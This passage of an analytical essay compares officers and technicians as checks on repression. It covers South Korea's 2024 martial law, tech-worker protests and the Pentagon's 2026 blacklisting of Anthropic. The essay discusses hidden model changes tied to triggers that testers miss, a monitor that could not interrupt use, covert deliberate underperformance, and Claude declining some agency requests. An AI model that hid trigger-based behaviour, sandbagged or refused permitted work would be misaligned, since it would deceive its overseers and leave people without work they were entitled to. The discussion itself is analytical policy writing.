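Neither letter visibly changed what the unit did, and the 2014 refusal did not stop the surveillance it condemned. The 43 refusers had specialised skills, but they were mostly reservists and a small fraction of a unit of thousands, and the army could assign other people to their tasks. Their announcement also gave it time to do so. The unit may have made changes that outsiders cannot see, and some analysts may have rejected targets without telling anyone.

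### What approval is worth in the square

A targeting cell can block an order only if the machines cannot fire without its approval and the ruler cannot get that approval from someone else in time. Of the 20,000 people in the square, the software would flag about 10,000 as demonstrators. Twenty analysts who spent 20 seconds on each could clear the list in under three hours. If they spent ten minutes on each, they would need more than 83 hours, which is longer than the three-day crackdown. The cell could therefore block much of the order by checking every target carefully.

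The ruler could respond by removing the list. A commander would declare anyone still in the square after eight o'clock a target, and that one decision would replace 10,000, much as the Israeli army reportedly gave general approval to Lavender's nominations. The analysts would have nothing left to approve, and the person who could refuse would be the commander, a traditional officer.

Many of the analysts are also soldiers. Intelligence officers approved the targets in the Israeli cells, and the American corps used its own troops. So discretion can move from a rifleman or pilot to a targeting cell and still stay inside the army, under the same discipline and commanders, even when contractors built the software.

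A ruler cannot direct a year of repression with one order of this kind, because he does not yet know who his opponents are. The people who check alerts have many small chances to be lenient. An analyst who wrongly clears one household each working day spares about 250 in a year. That matters to those families, but it reduces total arrests only if the police run out of names before they run out of time, which usually won't happen when a system flags 10,000 people to find ten.

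## Officers and technicians compared: cohesion, visibility and willingness to refuse

A ruler who replaces officers with technicians is safer only if the technicians are less likely to stop him. Three measures help compare the two groups. Cohesion is how far people who refuse can expect others to act with them. Visibility is who can see a refusal or deliberate slowdown, and how soon. Willingness is whether people refuse, and what they lose if they do.

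Visibility can help or hurt the person who refuses. Colleagues who see the refusal may join him, but a ruler who sees it first can have him arrested.

### South Korea, 3 December 2024

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law at 22:27. The National Assembly could demand its end, so Yoon had to keep lawmakers from voting. The Constitutional Court, which later removed him from office, found that he told the army's special forces to break down the doors and drag out the people inside (ruling in English in Korea Pro, *Full text*, 2025). Police blocked the entrances, and soldiers arrived by helicopter and broke windows to get in. Some lawmakers climbed over the walls, and at 01:02 the Assembly voted to end martial law.

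The helicopters needed approval from Colonel Kim Moon-sang to cross Seoul's airspace, according to *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025). He refused three times, first at 22:46, because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. The helicopters reached the Assembly at 23:40, about 40 minutes later than they would have without his refusals.

Won describes eleven army officers who refused or stalled that night. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had orders to bring the lawmakers out, but told his troops not to cross the bridge to the island where the Assembly stands. The legal director of the 1st Corps reported that its orders were illegal, and the corps sent no troops, although other corps did. All seven members of one command's legal office objected to seizing the election commission's servers. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) also describes a brigade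 commander who kept the live ammunition himself and ordered his soldiers to avoid contact with civilians.

Some soldiers resisted less openly. A lawmaker told The Korea Times (2024) that troops sent to the election commission delayed carrying out their orders by eating instant noodles at a nearby convenience store. The lawmaker also alleged that a major who questioned the orders was severely beaten and had to go anyway. Resistance at the commission was only partial. The Constitutional Court found that soldiers there restricted access, took the phones of staff on duty and recorded the computer systems, but according to the lawmaker, they removed no servers.

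The justices concluded that the quick vote was possible only because of public resistance and the "passive execution of duties" by soldiers and police. Hong's *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* notes that the justices had questioned 16 witnesses and that no justice dissented. But they did not say how to divide the credit between the colonels and the citizens who barricaded the building. An opinion article, Asia News Network's *Who do the soldiers stand for?*, argues that democracy would have died that night if the helicopters had come 40 minutes earlier, the troops at the bridge had crossed it and the special forces had quickly dragged the lawmakers out. The earlier arrival might not have been enough by itself. The special forces would have had about two hours before the vote instead of 82 minutes, and soldiers who avoided violence for 82 minutes might have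 avoided it for two hours.

Most of the generals obeyed. The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) reports that a Seoul court sentenced five former commanders to between nine and 18 years for sending troops and organising teams to arrest politicians. One of them, Lee Jin-woo, the head of the Capital Defense Command, received 15 years. He told prosecutors that Yoon had suggested using four soldiers to carry each lawmaker out, according to The Korea Times' *Yoon gave specific orders for martial law arrests, says army commander* (2024). He also testified that he had trusted that the president's decision was legitimate, according to StratNews Global's *South Korea*. The colonel who held up the helicopters was the operations director of Lee's command.

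Several people obeyed one order and refused the next. The national police chief sent officers to close off the Assembly but did not help to arrest lawmakers. He was sentenced to 12 years in prison, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. SOFX's *South Korean Special Forces Commander Refused Orders from President* (2024) described the special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, as having defied Yoon. He was sentenced to nine years because he had also deployed his troops. Yoon received a life sentence, and the verdict on his appeal is due on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

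Won's account suggests that, apart from the seven lawyers, the officers who refused had little shared plan and mostly decided alone, each at his own post. South Korean law forbids soldiers to sign collective petitions about their service, a ban that the Constitutional Court had upheld seven months earlier, according to The Korea Times' *Constitutional court upholds ban on collective action by commissioned officers* (2024). But rank gave the officers another kind of cohesion, because their soldiers took orders from them. Colonel Cho didn't have to persuade his soldiers one by one to stay on their side of the bridge. A programmer who refuses can bring others with him only by persuading them.

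Asia News Network suggests that the generals obeyed partly because of their age, since Koreans in their mid-fifties may take democracy less for granted than those in their mid-forties. Another likely reason is that a president has more say over who becomes a general than over who becomes a colonel. Ties among officers can also serve a ruler. *From privilege to stigma?* (Hwang, 2026) describes the Korea Military Academy as one of the clearest paths to the top of the armed forces for decades. Two of the country's dictators relied on a faction of academy graduates from their home province. After the martial law crisis, a record share of army promotions went to officers from outside the academy, according to KBS World's *Ex-Marine Investigator Promoted to Brigadier General*.

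### When whole armies refuse

South Korea had been a democracy for decades, and its courts were still working on the night of the order. Armies under dictators refuse less reliably. *Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) examines 40 occasions between 1946 and 2014 when a mostly peaceful mass movement tried to bring down an autocrat and the police failed to contain it. The army used large-scale violence against the protesters in 19 cases, declined to in 15 (a "loyalty shift" in the paper's terms), and staged a coup in six.

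The army failed the ruler in 21 of 40 cases, but this overstates how often armed men refuse. Croissant and colleagues counted only protests of at least 1,000 people that had already met at least medium-scale repression. Police officers and security agents had usually tried to stop these protests before the ruler turned to the army, and most of these officers and agents presumably obeyed. The count also leaves out protests they crushed without the army's help.

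The dataset treats each army as a single actor, so it measures cohesion only at its strongest, when the whole institution refuses, and does not count scattered refusals. In Beijing in 1989 some soldiers fraternised with demonstrators, but no intact unit joined them, and the army killed hundreds of people.

A ruler nearly always falls when the whole army refuses to obey. Rulers lost power within a year in 13 of the 15 loyalty shifts and after all six coups. But four of the coups only produced a new dictator, a risk for any population whose protector is an intermediate principal. Even when armies obeyed and attacked the protesters, 12 of the 19 rulers fell within a year.

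Armies used violence more often when rulers had filled senior posts with their own ethnic, religious or regional group, in 11 of 17 cases compared with eight of the other 23. Setting up rival forces to watch the army did not have the same effect, since armies with such rivals defended the ruler in only 12 of 28 cases. Armies with a record of serious abuses used violence in 14 of 25 cases and the rest in five of 15, perhaps because officers with crimes to hide have more to fear from a new government. The groups are small and overlap, so none of these comparisons isolates a cause.

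The same researchers also studied Burma, Sudan and East Germany more closely. According to GIGA, the German research institute that hosted the project, dictators fell when they could not credibly promise rewards to the military leadership or threaten defectors with severe enough punishment. A ruler could use both methods on technicians and could also hire them from his own region or sect. He would have fewer candidates than for soldiers, though, because an army can train almost any loyal young man to carry a rifle but not to maintain a targeting system.

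### Technicians who refused

Nobody has compiled a comparable dataset for technicians. The evidence consists of cases that became public, most of which involve employees of American companies.

| Case | Who objected | Cost to them | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaroid, 1970 to 1977 | Two employees and the small movement they founded | One resigned and the company dismissed the other | Polaroid left South Africa after seven years |
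| Google, 2018 | About 4,000 people who signed a letter | About a dozen resigned | Google let the contract expire and other companies continued |
| Google, 2024 | Staff who held sit-ins and their supporters | About 50 dismissals, by the organisers' count | The contract continued |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Staff who protested at events and offices | Several dismissals, four of them in late August | Microsoft withdrew some services a month later |

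Google's staff had the clearest success. In March 2018 news reports revealed that the company was helping Project Maven to analyse drone footage with AI. About 4,000 of its roughly 85,000 employees signed a letter objecting to the work, and in June Google said that it would not renew the contract, though it kept working on the project until the contract ended in March 2019. The Pentagon turned to other companies, so the work continued without Google, and Maven grew into the system that American forces used against Iran.

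Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that nine Google engineers had refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that isolates computers from other networks and that Google needed to win secret government work. The company postponed the feature. The nine had no more formal authority than the people who signed the letter. Their power came from being assigned the job and agreeing among themselves not to do it. By 2024, however, Google was selling isolated cloud systems to American defence and intelligence agencies.

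Google's managers had become less patient by then. In April 2024 employees occupied offices in New York and California to protest against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and more within the week. At Microsoft, employees who objected to its work for Israel interrupted the company's anniversary celebration in 2025 and later occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft dismissed protesters both times. It then cut off services to the Israeli unit that had stored Palestinians' phone calls, but the *Guardian* had already revealed the archive, so the protests may not have caused the decision.

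The Polaroid case lasted longer. In 1970 Caroline Hunter, a chemist, and Ken Williams, a photographer, learned that South Africa was using their employer's instant cameras for the passbooks that controlled where black people could live and work. They organised a boycott. Williams resigned, and Polaroid dismissed Hunter in 1971. By then the company had promised to stop selling to the South African government, but its local distributor secretly continued. Polaroid withdrew from the country in 1977, after the *Boston Globe* exposed those sales. The government didn't abolish the passbooks until 1986.

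All of these people objected openly, so the public knows about them. René Carmille is the best-known technician said to have refused covertly. He ran the National Statistics Service of Vichy France, the government that collaborated with Nazi Germany, and controlled the service's punch-card machines. The Vichy office for Jewish affairs wanted the service to process about 110,000 forms on Jews. According to La Jaune et la Rouge (2020), Carmille gave spoken instructions to delay the work. After three years the service had produced only anonymous totals, which were still unfinished when he was arrested in February 1944. He died in the Dachau concentration camp the following year.

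*La Jaune et la Rouge* is the magazine of the engineering school that Carmille attended, and its account is sympathetic. Historians dispute how much he sabotaged and how many people it saved. The spoken instructions left few traces, and an overworked office short of machines would also have finished late. Carmille had also helped to create the danger. *Significance*, a statistics magazine, recounts that he designed a national identity number and proposed a census that would, among other things, identify Jews. The police did not depend on him, however, and in July 1942 the Paris police arrested about 13,000 Jews using card files that clerks had compiled by hand.

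If the sympathetic account is right, Carmille succeeded for three years because the people waiting for the results couldn't tell sabotage from slow work. But unlike an ordinary technician, he was a senior army official who headed the service and could order his staff to slow down.

### Technicians who helped

The same skills have helped governments catch their opponents. African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression* cites a 2019 *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei technicians had helped security agencies in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. Huawei denied wrongdoing, and both governments disputed the story.

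In the *Journal*'s account, a Ugandan surveillance unit spent days trying to read the messages of Bobi Wine, a singer turned opposition politician, then asked Huawei's staff for help. The staff got into his chat group within two days. The authorities used the information to stop a planned rally and arrest Wine and dozens of supporters. In Zambia, Huawei technicians reportedly helped find bloggers who had criticised the president. The newspaper found no evidence that executives in China knew of this or approved it.

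If the report is accurate, a few technicians working in the same building as the police helped them make arrests they couldn't manage alone. Nobody reported that any of the technicians objected or suffered for helping. They also knew who the target was, so distance from the victim cannot explain their cooperation. They were foreigners whose employer wanted to keep its customer, and Wine's supporters were not their neighbours. Rulers have chosen soldiers from other regions for similar reasons. In 1980, South Korea's Chun Doo-hwan sent troops from his home province to put down protests in Kwangju.

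The record of technicians who help is probably much less complete than that of technicians who refuse. Protest letters are meant for publication, but journalists have nothing to report when an engineer quietly fixes a police database. Counting the known cases would therefore make technicians look more rebellious than they are.

### What a commander can see

An officer's refusal is usually obvious to his superiors. When Colonel Kim turned down the flight request, the special forces knew within seconds. Colonel Cho's superiors could have seen that his troops were on the wrong side of a bridge. Delays are easier to excuse, but a commander can still recognize one because he knows roughly how long a bus ride across Seoul should take.

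Managers find software work harder to judge, because few of them know how long a repair should take and some can't read the code. They may also lack basic records of what people do on a system. In September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the US Army's chief technology officer for information systems, signed a memo about an early version of Next Generation Command and Control, which connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The defence company Anduril was building it with Palantir and other firms. "We cannot see what users are doing," the memo stated, according to a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg (2025). The army also couldn't control who saw which data or verify that the software was secure.

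Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, a summary of the coverage, adds that the system kept no log of activity and gave every authorised user unrestricted access to its data. Someone could therefore delete a target or copy a file without any record of who did it. Chiulli was worried about enemy hackers and leaks, but the missing log would have hidden conscientious objectors too.

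Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot. Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* reports that the army had reduced several of the risks. The army's chief information officer said that most of the problems took days or weeks to fix. In June 2026 the army moved the system from prototype to delivery under Anduril's lead (U.S. Army, *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026). DefenseScoop (2026) reports that this is part of a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion.

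A system that keeps logs exposes some refusals by technicians better than a commander can detect refusals among his troops. The log records who changed a setting, when and from which computer, and an auditor can read it years later. An officer who ignores an order can say that the radio failed, which may be much harder to disprove.

Logs are less useful for catching a developer who does his job badly on purpose. A log can show that he worked on the face-matching software for three weeks, but not that a more willing colleague would have finished in one. If the software still fails to recognize people in the rain, he can truthfully say that rain is a hard problem. The ruler could have another expert check the work, but he would need to find one he trusted more than the first. Covert delay is therefore the technicians' main advantage over officers, although it helps little if a crackdown ends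 before the work is due.

### Oath, contract and the cost of obeying

Officers swear an oath and can go to prison for breaking the law or disobeying orders. Most technicians have only an employment contract, and their employer can usually do no worse than dismiss them, which should make it easier for them to refuse. Yet the Korean colonels stopped or delayed soldiers within an hour, while most of the protesting employees took months to have any effect.

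An oath can give an officer a reason to refuse that his colleagues will recognise. Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki, who had orders to drag out lawmakers and disperse citizens, later testified that his duty to obey applied only to missions that defended the nation and its people. Another soldier, Lee Jin-woo, took his duty to mean trusting the president. South Korean law may soon give clearer support to officers like Kim. Hwang (2026) reports in *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?* that the defence ministry is considering rules that would let soldiers object to orders of doubtful legality and sometimes refuse them. In another case arising from martial law, an appeals court held that public officials need not follow unlawful instructions (The Korea Herald, *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*).

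Officers also have to think about what happens to them if they obey and the ruler loses. Suppose an officer believes that the ruler will fail with probability q. If he obeys and the ruler fails, he suffers a punishment J. If he refuses and the ruler succeeds, he suffers K. Leaving conscience and rewards aside, refusing is safer when

q × J > (1 − q) × K, or equivalently q > K/(J + K).

If the punishments for refusing and obeying are equally bad, he should refuse once he thinks the ruler is more likely than not to fail. If the punishment for refusing is three times as bad, perhaps because it is death rather than prison, he needs to be more than 75 per cent sure that the ruler will fail.

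South Korean soldiers have been punished both for resisting and for obeying. Kim Oh-rang and Jeong Seon-yeop died resisting the military coup of December 1979, which succeeded. The government awarded them medals in 2026, according to the Korean news report *12·12 군사반란 항거한 김오랑·정선엽, 46년 만에 '충무무공훈장' 받는다* (오, 2026). In 2024 the president's attempt to impose martial law failed. Colonel Kim Moon-sang became a brigadier general, according to The Korea Herald's *Officer who resisted pressure in Marine death probe promoted to general*, and the generals who obeyed went to prison. Even then, covert resistance could look bad afterwards. The Straits Times' *South Korea’s Defence Ministry punishes generals tied to Dec 3 martial law* reports that the ministry suspended a colonel for two months for dereliction of duty because he had delayed after receiving orders to deploy, instead of going to the assigned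 site.

For most technicians J is close to zero. Courts seldom punish a programmer for what a government did with his software, so he has no selfish reason to refuse, even if the ruler is likely to fall. Secrecy lowers J further. The court that sentenced Yoon acquitted a retired colonel and a police official because prosecutors hadn't shown that they knew of the unconstitutional purpose and agreed to it. A developer who worked on one component, in a team forbidden to discuss the others, would have a better defence than they did.

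Secrecy also keeps technicians from learning that there is anything to refuse. Google and Microsoft employees learned about much of what they objected to from the press. The Korean officers had vague orders too, but Colonel Kim's job was to ask what a flight was for before approving it, so an unclear answer gave him a reason to refuse, whereas a developer with an unclear specification normally asks for a better one and carries on.

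The right to resign lets technicians avoid acting against their conscience, but it may help the ruler by removing people who would have refused orders. Suppose ten out of 100 technicians would refuse to take part in repression, and each order needs the agreement of five technicians picked at random. There is about a 42 per cent chance that the five will include at least one of the ten, who would block the order. If all ten resign in protest, that chance falls to zero. An officer usually can't resign in the middle of an operation, so one who objects is still at his post when the order arrives.

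Distance from the victims probably makes refusal less likely, but the cases give only mixed support. Soldiers in Seoul stood face to face with people who might have been their relatives, and avoided hurting them. Armies whose senior posts were filled with loyalists from one group were more willing to attack people outside it. But Google's 4,000 signatories objected even though they had never met the people in the drone footage, and the Huawei technicians reportedly helped to track a man whose name they knew. The technicians' beliefs about the work and their employers' wishes may have mattered as much as their distance from the victims.

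### Five people and one order

The number of people who might refuse matters less than how the work is arranged and whether they decide separately. Suppose that five people handle an order and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of refusing. If all five must approve the order, it fails with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. If they are interchangeable, so that any one of them can carry it out, it fails only when all five refuse, with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent.

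Now suppose that they always decide alike, because they share the same views or all follow the same leader. They refuse together 20 per cent of the time and agree together the rest of the time, so the arrangement makes no difference.

| How the five decide | Joint approval fails | Interchangeable staff fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 67% | 0.03% |
| All alike | 20% | 20% |

Moving the same five independent people from one arrangement to the other changes the failure rate about 2,000-fold, while doubling their number under joint approval only raises the failure rate from 67 to 89 per cent. Cohesion makes joint approval easier for a ruler to get past, because five people who think alike are in effect one potential objector instead of five.

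Real groups fall in between. Suppose the five decide independently nine times out of ten, but one time in ten something makes them all decide alike, such as a massacre on the news or a colleague they all respect. Interchangeable staff then fail about 2 per cent of the time, more than 60 times as often as before. Joint approval fails about 62 per cent of the time, slightly less often than before. Hiring 500 interchangeable people instead of five would hardly change the 2 per cent, because extra staff can replace individual objectors but don't help the ruler when something leads everyone to refuse.

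This helps to explain why officers matter so much in an army. Ordinary soldiers are largely interchangeable. If 20,000 of them each had an independent 20 per cent chance of refusing, about 16,000 would still obey, and a ruler who needed 5,000 would still have more than enough. The soldiers can stop him only if they refuse together, and officers can bring that about by holding back whole units or by showing everyone that the army will not fight. Colonel Kim had a different kind of power. The flight needed his approval as well as that of the people who had ordered it, so his refusal did not need cohesion to work.

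Most technicians are in the weakest position in the table because they are interchangeable and decide separately. The nine engineers at Google escaped this position for a while by agreeing with one another about work the company had assigned them. A ruler who understood this would give several people the same access and keep the teams apart. A legislature that wanted technicians or officials to be able to stop an illegal order would require signatures from several people with different employers and loyalties.

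In a three-day crackdown, technicians would have almost no time to organise. Officers already have a chain of command and each other's phone numbers, and some of their approvals take effect within minutes. Google's employees needed about three months to get from the first news reports to the company's decision. A year of repression would give technicians enough time to organise, but they would have to find one another on networks the ruler could read, and he could dismiss the organisers, as Google did in 2024.

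## Whether a government can compel or replace a supplier that refuses

A government whose supplier refuses a job can try to force it to cooperate, or it can buy from someone else, just as a company can dismiss engineers who refuse and hire others. In 2026 the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, threatened to compel Anthropic, then began replacing and punishing it. The two sides fought in two courts, so the case has left an unusually full record. But in the United States a company can sue the government and sometimes win, while most of the rulers relevant to this subject face no such courts.

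### From a contract to a blacklist

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the defence department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to Judge Rita Lin's 2026 judgment in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California). Anthropic's usage policy let the department use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the software would pick a target and launch the weapon without a person's approval.

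In autumn 2025 the department wanted Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. A supplier that signs such a clause has no contractual ground to object later to a lawful use it thinks is wrong. The limits then depend on legislators and courts, and on who decides what the law means in an emergency.

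Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such weapons and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do with data on Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers.

Anthropic may also have offered a compromise. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, later declared that at a meeting on 4 December the company's leaders had proposed exceptions that the department could get by calling Anthropic in real time. This would have put the company's executives in the same position as Colonel Kim in Seoul, whose approval the helicopters needed to fly. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

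At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors, and that they would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that bars a company from defence work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies put defence orders ahead of other orders. Judge Lin observed that the threats contradicted each other, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger and the second as essential to national security.

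Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two different laws. Negotiations still continued briefly. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

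### Who controlled the model

The military used a special version of Claude, delivered through other companies' platforms. Once a copy was in place, Anthropic could not access it, change it, shut it down or read what users typed. A monitor scored prompts for risk, but it could not interrupt anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. To change how Claude behaved, Anthropic had to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers would test before letting anyone use it.

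Judge Lin therefore called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". If an official had used Claude to watch Americans on a large scale, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a newspaper, as Microsoft did with the archive of Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft could then switch off services that ran on its own machines. The companies that ran Claude's servers were better placed to stop it than Anthropic, which could have complained, sued or declined to provide the next model.

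Michael nevertheless warned in the memo behind the designation that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The government produced no evidence that Anthropic had any way to do this, and later dropped the claim. It kept the narrower claim that a future model might arrive with a hidden change that the department's tests would miss.

This second fear has some basis. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 10,000 situations. A thousand randomly chosen tests would have about a 10 per cent chance of revealing the problem (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), and 10,000 tests about 63 per cent. A supplier could also hide a change by tying it to circumstances that testers were unlikely to recreate. At the hearing in May, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao called the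 technology "a fundamental black box".

But all such models are black boxes, and the government conceded to Judge Lin that Anthropic's was no riskier than others. It argued instead that it could no longer trust the company. A supplier that objects to some uses has more reason than an indifferent one to train the objection into its model. However, a supplier planning sabotage would be unwise to announce its objections first and offer to help the customer leave. The department had also audited its existing Anthropic software for malicious changes and did not claim to have found any.

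Claude had declined work for a government user at least once. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version, which refused some of its requests. When Anthropic learned of the problem, it and its partners changed the arrangement so that the agency could do its work. The military had a different version, but the episode gave the department a real example of a model refusing an official's request.

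### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws with similar wording, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Judge Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. On 25 September a D.C. Circuit panel ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
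| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful, 2–1 |

Judge Lin read the first law as covering covert attacks, so she did not consider a company that argues openly over contract terms an adversary under it. She also found that Hegseth had skipped a required step, because nothing in the record showed he had considered milder measures.

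The D.C. Circuit case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority decided that the word doesn't always imply a bad motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, and the majority counted that training as manipulation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the company probably had "noble intentions" but that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

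*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) notes that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could, in theory, supply updates. The majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic could access a deployed model. The point about updates is hard to reconcile with Judge Lin's finding that nobody can update these models like ordinary software, unless "updates" means new models, which the department could test and reject.

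The majority also relied on a dispute over an operation abroad. Media reports in the court record identify it as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Michael said that an Anthropic executive, talking to another vendor, had questioned Claude's use in the operation. Amodei later told the department that he had no objection, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it. The majority concluded that the dispute had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

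Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

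The wording of the two laws explains only part of the difference. Judge Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the department had excluded the company because it rejected a contract term. But the judges were considering different measures. Judge Lin considered the president's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on private dealings with Anthropic, which the government's lawyers did not claim was authorised by any statute. The D.C. Circuit considered only an exclusion from the department's own supply chain.

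Neither court doubted that the department could stop buying from Anthropic. Judge Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its vendors, and her injunction did not require it to keep using Claude. The litigation was therefore about how far a government may go in punishing a supplier that refuses, and a government can replace that supplier without winning such a case.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.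 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What the refusal changed

Anthropic's refusal is not known to have stopped any operation. The company kept two uses out of its contract, but nothing in Judge Lin's account suggests that the department had tried to use Claude for either one and had to stop. Such a refusal might still discourage officials who take contracts seriously, but it would not deter an official who was willing to break the contract in secret.

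Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the department with AI. The announcement doesn't show how soon OpenAI's models could do Claude's work. In a memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards in the deal "safety theater", but he was writing about a rival that had just taken his customer.

Removing Claude from the military's systems was much slower. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its units 180 days, until 1 September, to do it. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) gives a later deadline of 30 September for ending all Anthropic-related activities. The removal was still going on when the D.C. Circuit ruled, 204 days after the order.

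Civilian agencies had moved faster. The government's personnel office blocked Claude as soon as the president posted his order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. Losing Claude may have disrupted them less, because an office worker can write her own summary, while an intelligence unit may have spent months building other software around it.

The long removal shows how much power a supplier in Anthropic's position would have if it also had a switch to cut off service. Under the earlier formula, a supplier that cut off service at once and took 204 days to replace would weaken repression for 56 per cent of a year. This figure is probably too high, since an army that lost its software overnight would hurry to replace it. Anthropic had no switch, so the department could keep using the old model until the new one was ready, and the comparable figure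 for its refusal is zero.

Claude probably also remained in use during the war in Iran. Hegseth had ordered Anthropic to continue its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation because it did not want to manage the department's access to AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Claude had run the language functions of Maven, which American forces used in that war, but these facts don't show what Claude contributed to any particular strike.

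Anthropic kept some bargaining power because it still made something the government wanted. In April it announced Mythos, a new model for defensive cybersecurity. White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on it, and news reports cited by Judge Lin indicated that the National Security Agency, part of the department that was removing Claude, had begun to deploy it. A government that can replace a supplier's current product may still need its future ones, which gives the supplier something to trade. This brokering would not stop an order that the government could carry out with software it already had.

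Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures that followed its refusal would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the threatened loss was at least 20 times the $100 million a year that the agreement could have brought in. Over 100 business customers told the company they had doubts about dealing with it. Judge Lin's injunction limited the damage, and Anthropic did not give in, but other suppliers could see what a refusal might cost them. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment.

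### What a government can compel

A government can force a supplier to give up a legal right much more easily than it can force the supplier to do good work. Anthropic's limits on the military were promises in a contract, and an order cancelling them would have required nothing further from the company because the model was already on the department's systems.

Seizing software is only slightly harder. A model is a set of files, and police can copy them from a server in their own country, with or without a warrant. The ruler then needs enough chips to run the model and administrators who know how.

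A ruler can seize an existing model, but he can't seize the next version, because nobody has made it yet. If he wants the model to recognise masked faces, or to stop declining certain tasks, somebody has to retrain it. The developers may do this badly on purpose, which is hard to detect, or they may leave. The Defense Production Act gives an American president power over a company's orders, but the company's engineers can still resign. A dictator can keep them in their jobs by closing the borders and threatening their families, but that doesn't make them work well.

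Compulsion therefore suits a three-day crackdown, because the ruler needs only what the company has already built. He could take over its servers on the first morning. Over a year, he would depend more and more on work done after the seizure.

Courts are slow compared with a crackdown. Anthropic sued on 9 March and won a temporary order from Judge Lin 17 days later, on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide. A three-day crackdown would probably be over before even an independent court ruled on it, unless a judge issued an emergency order and the people running the machines obeyed it. Courts could do more during a year of repression, but only in a country where the ruler hasn't chosen the judges.

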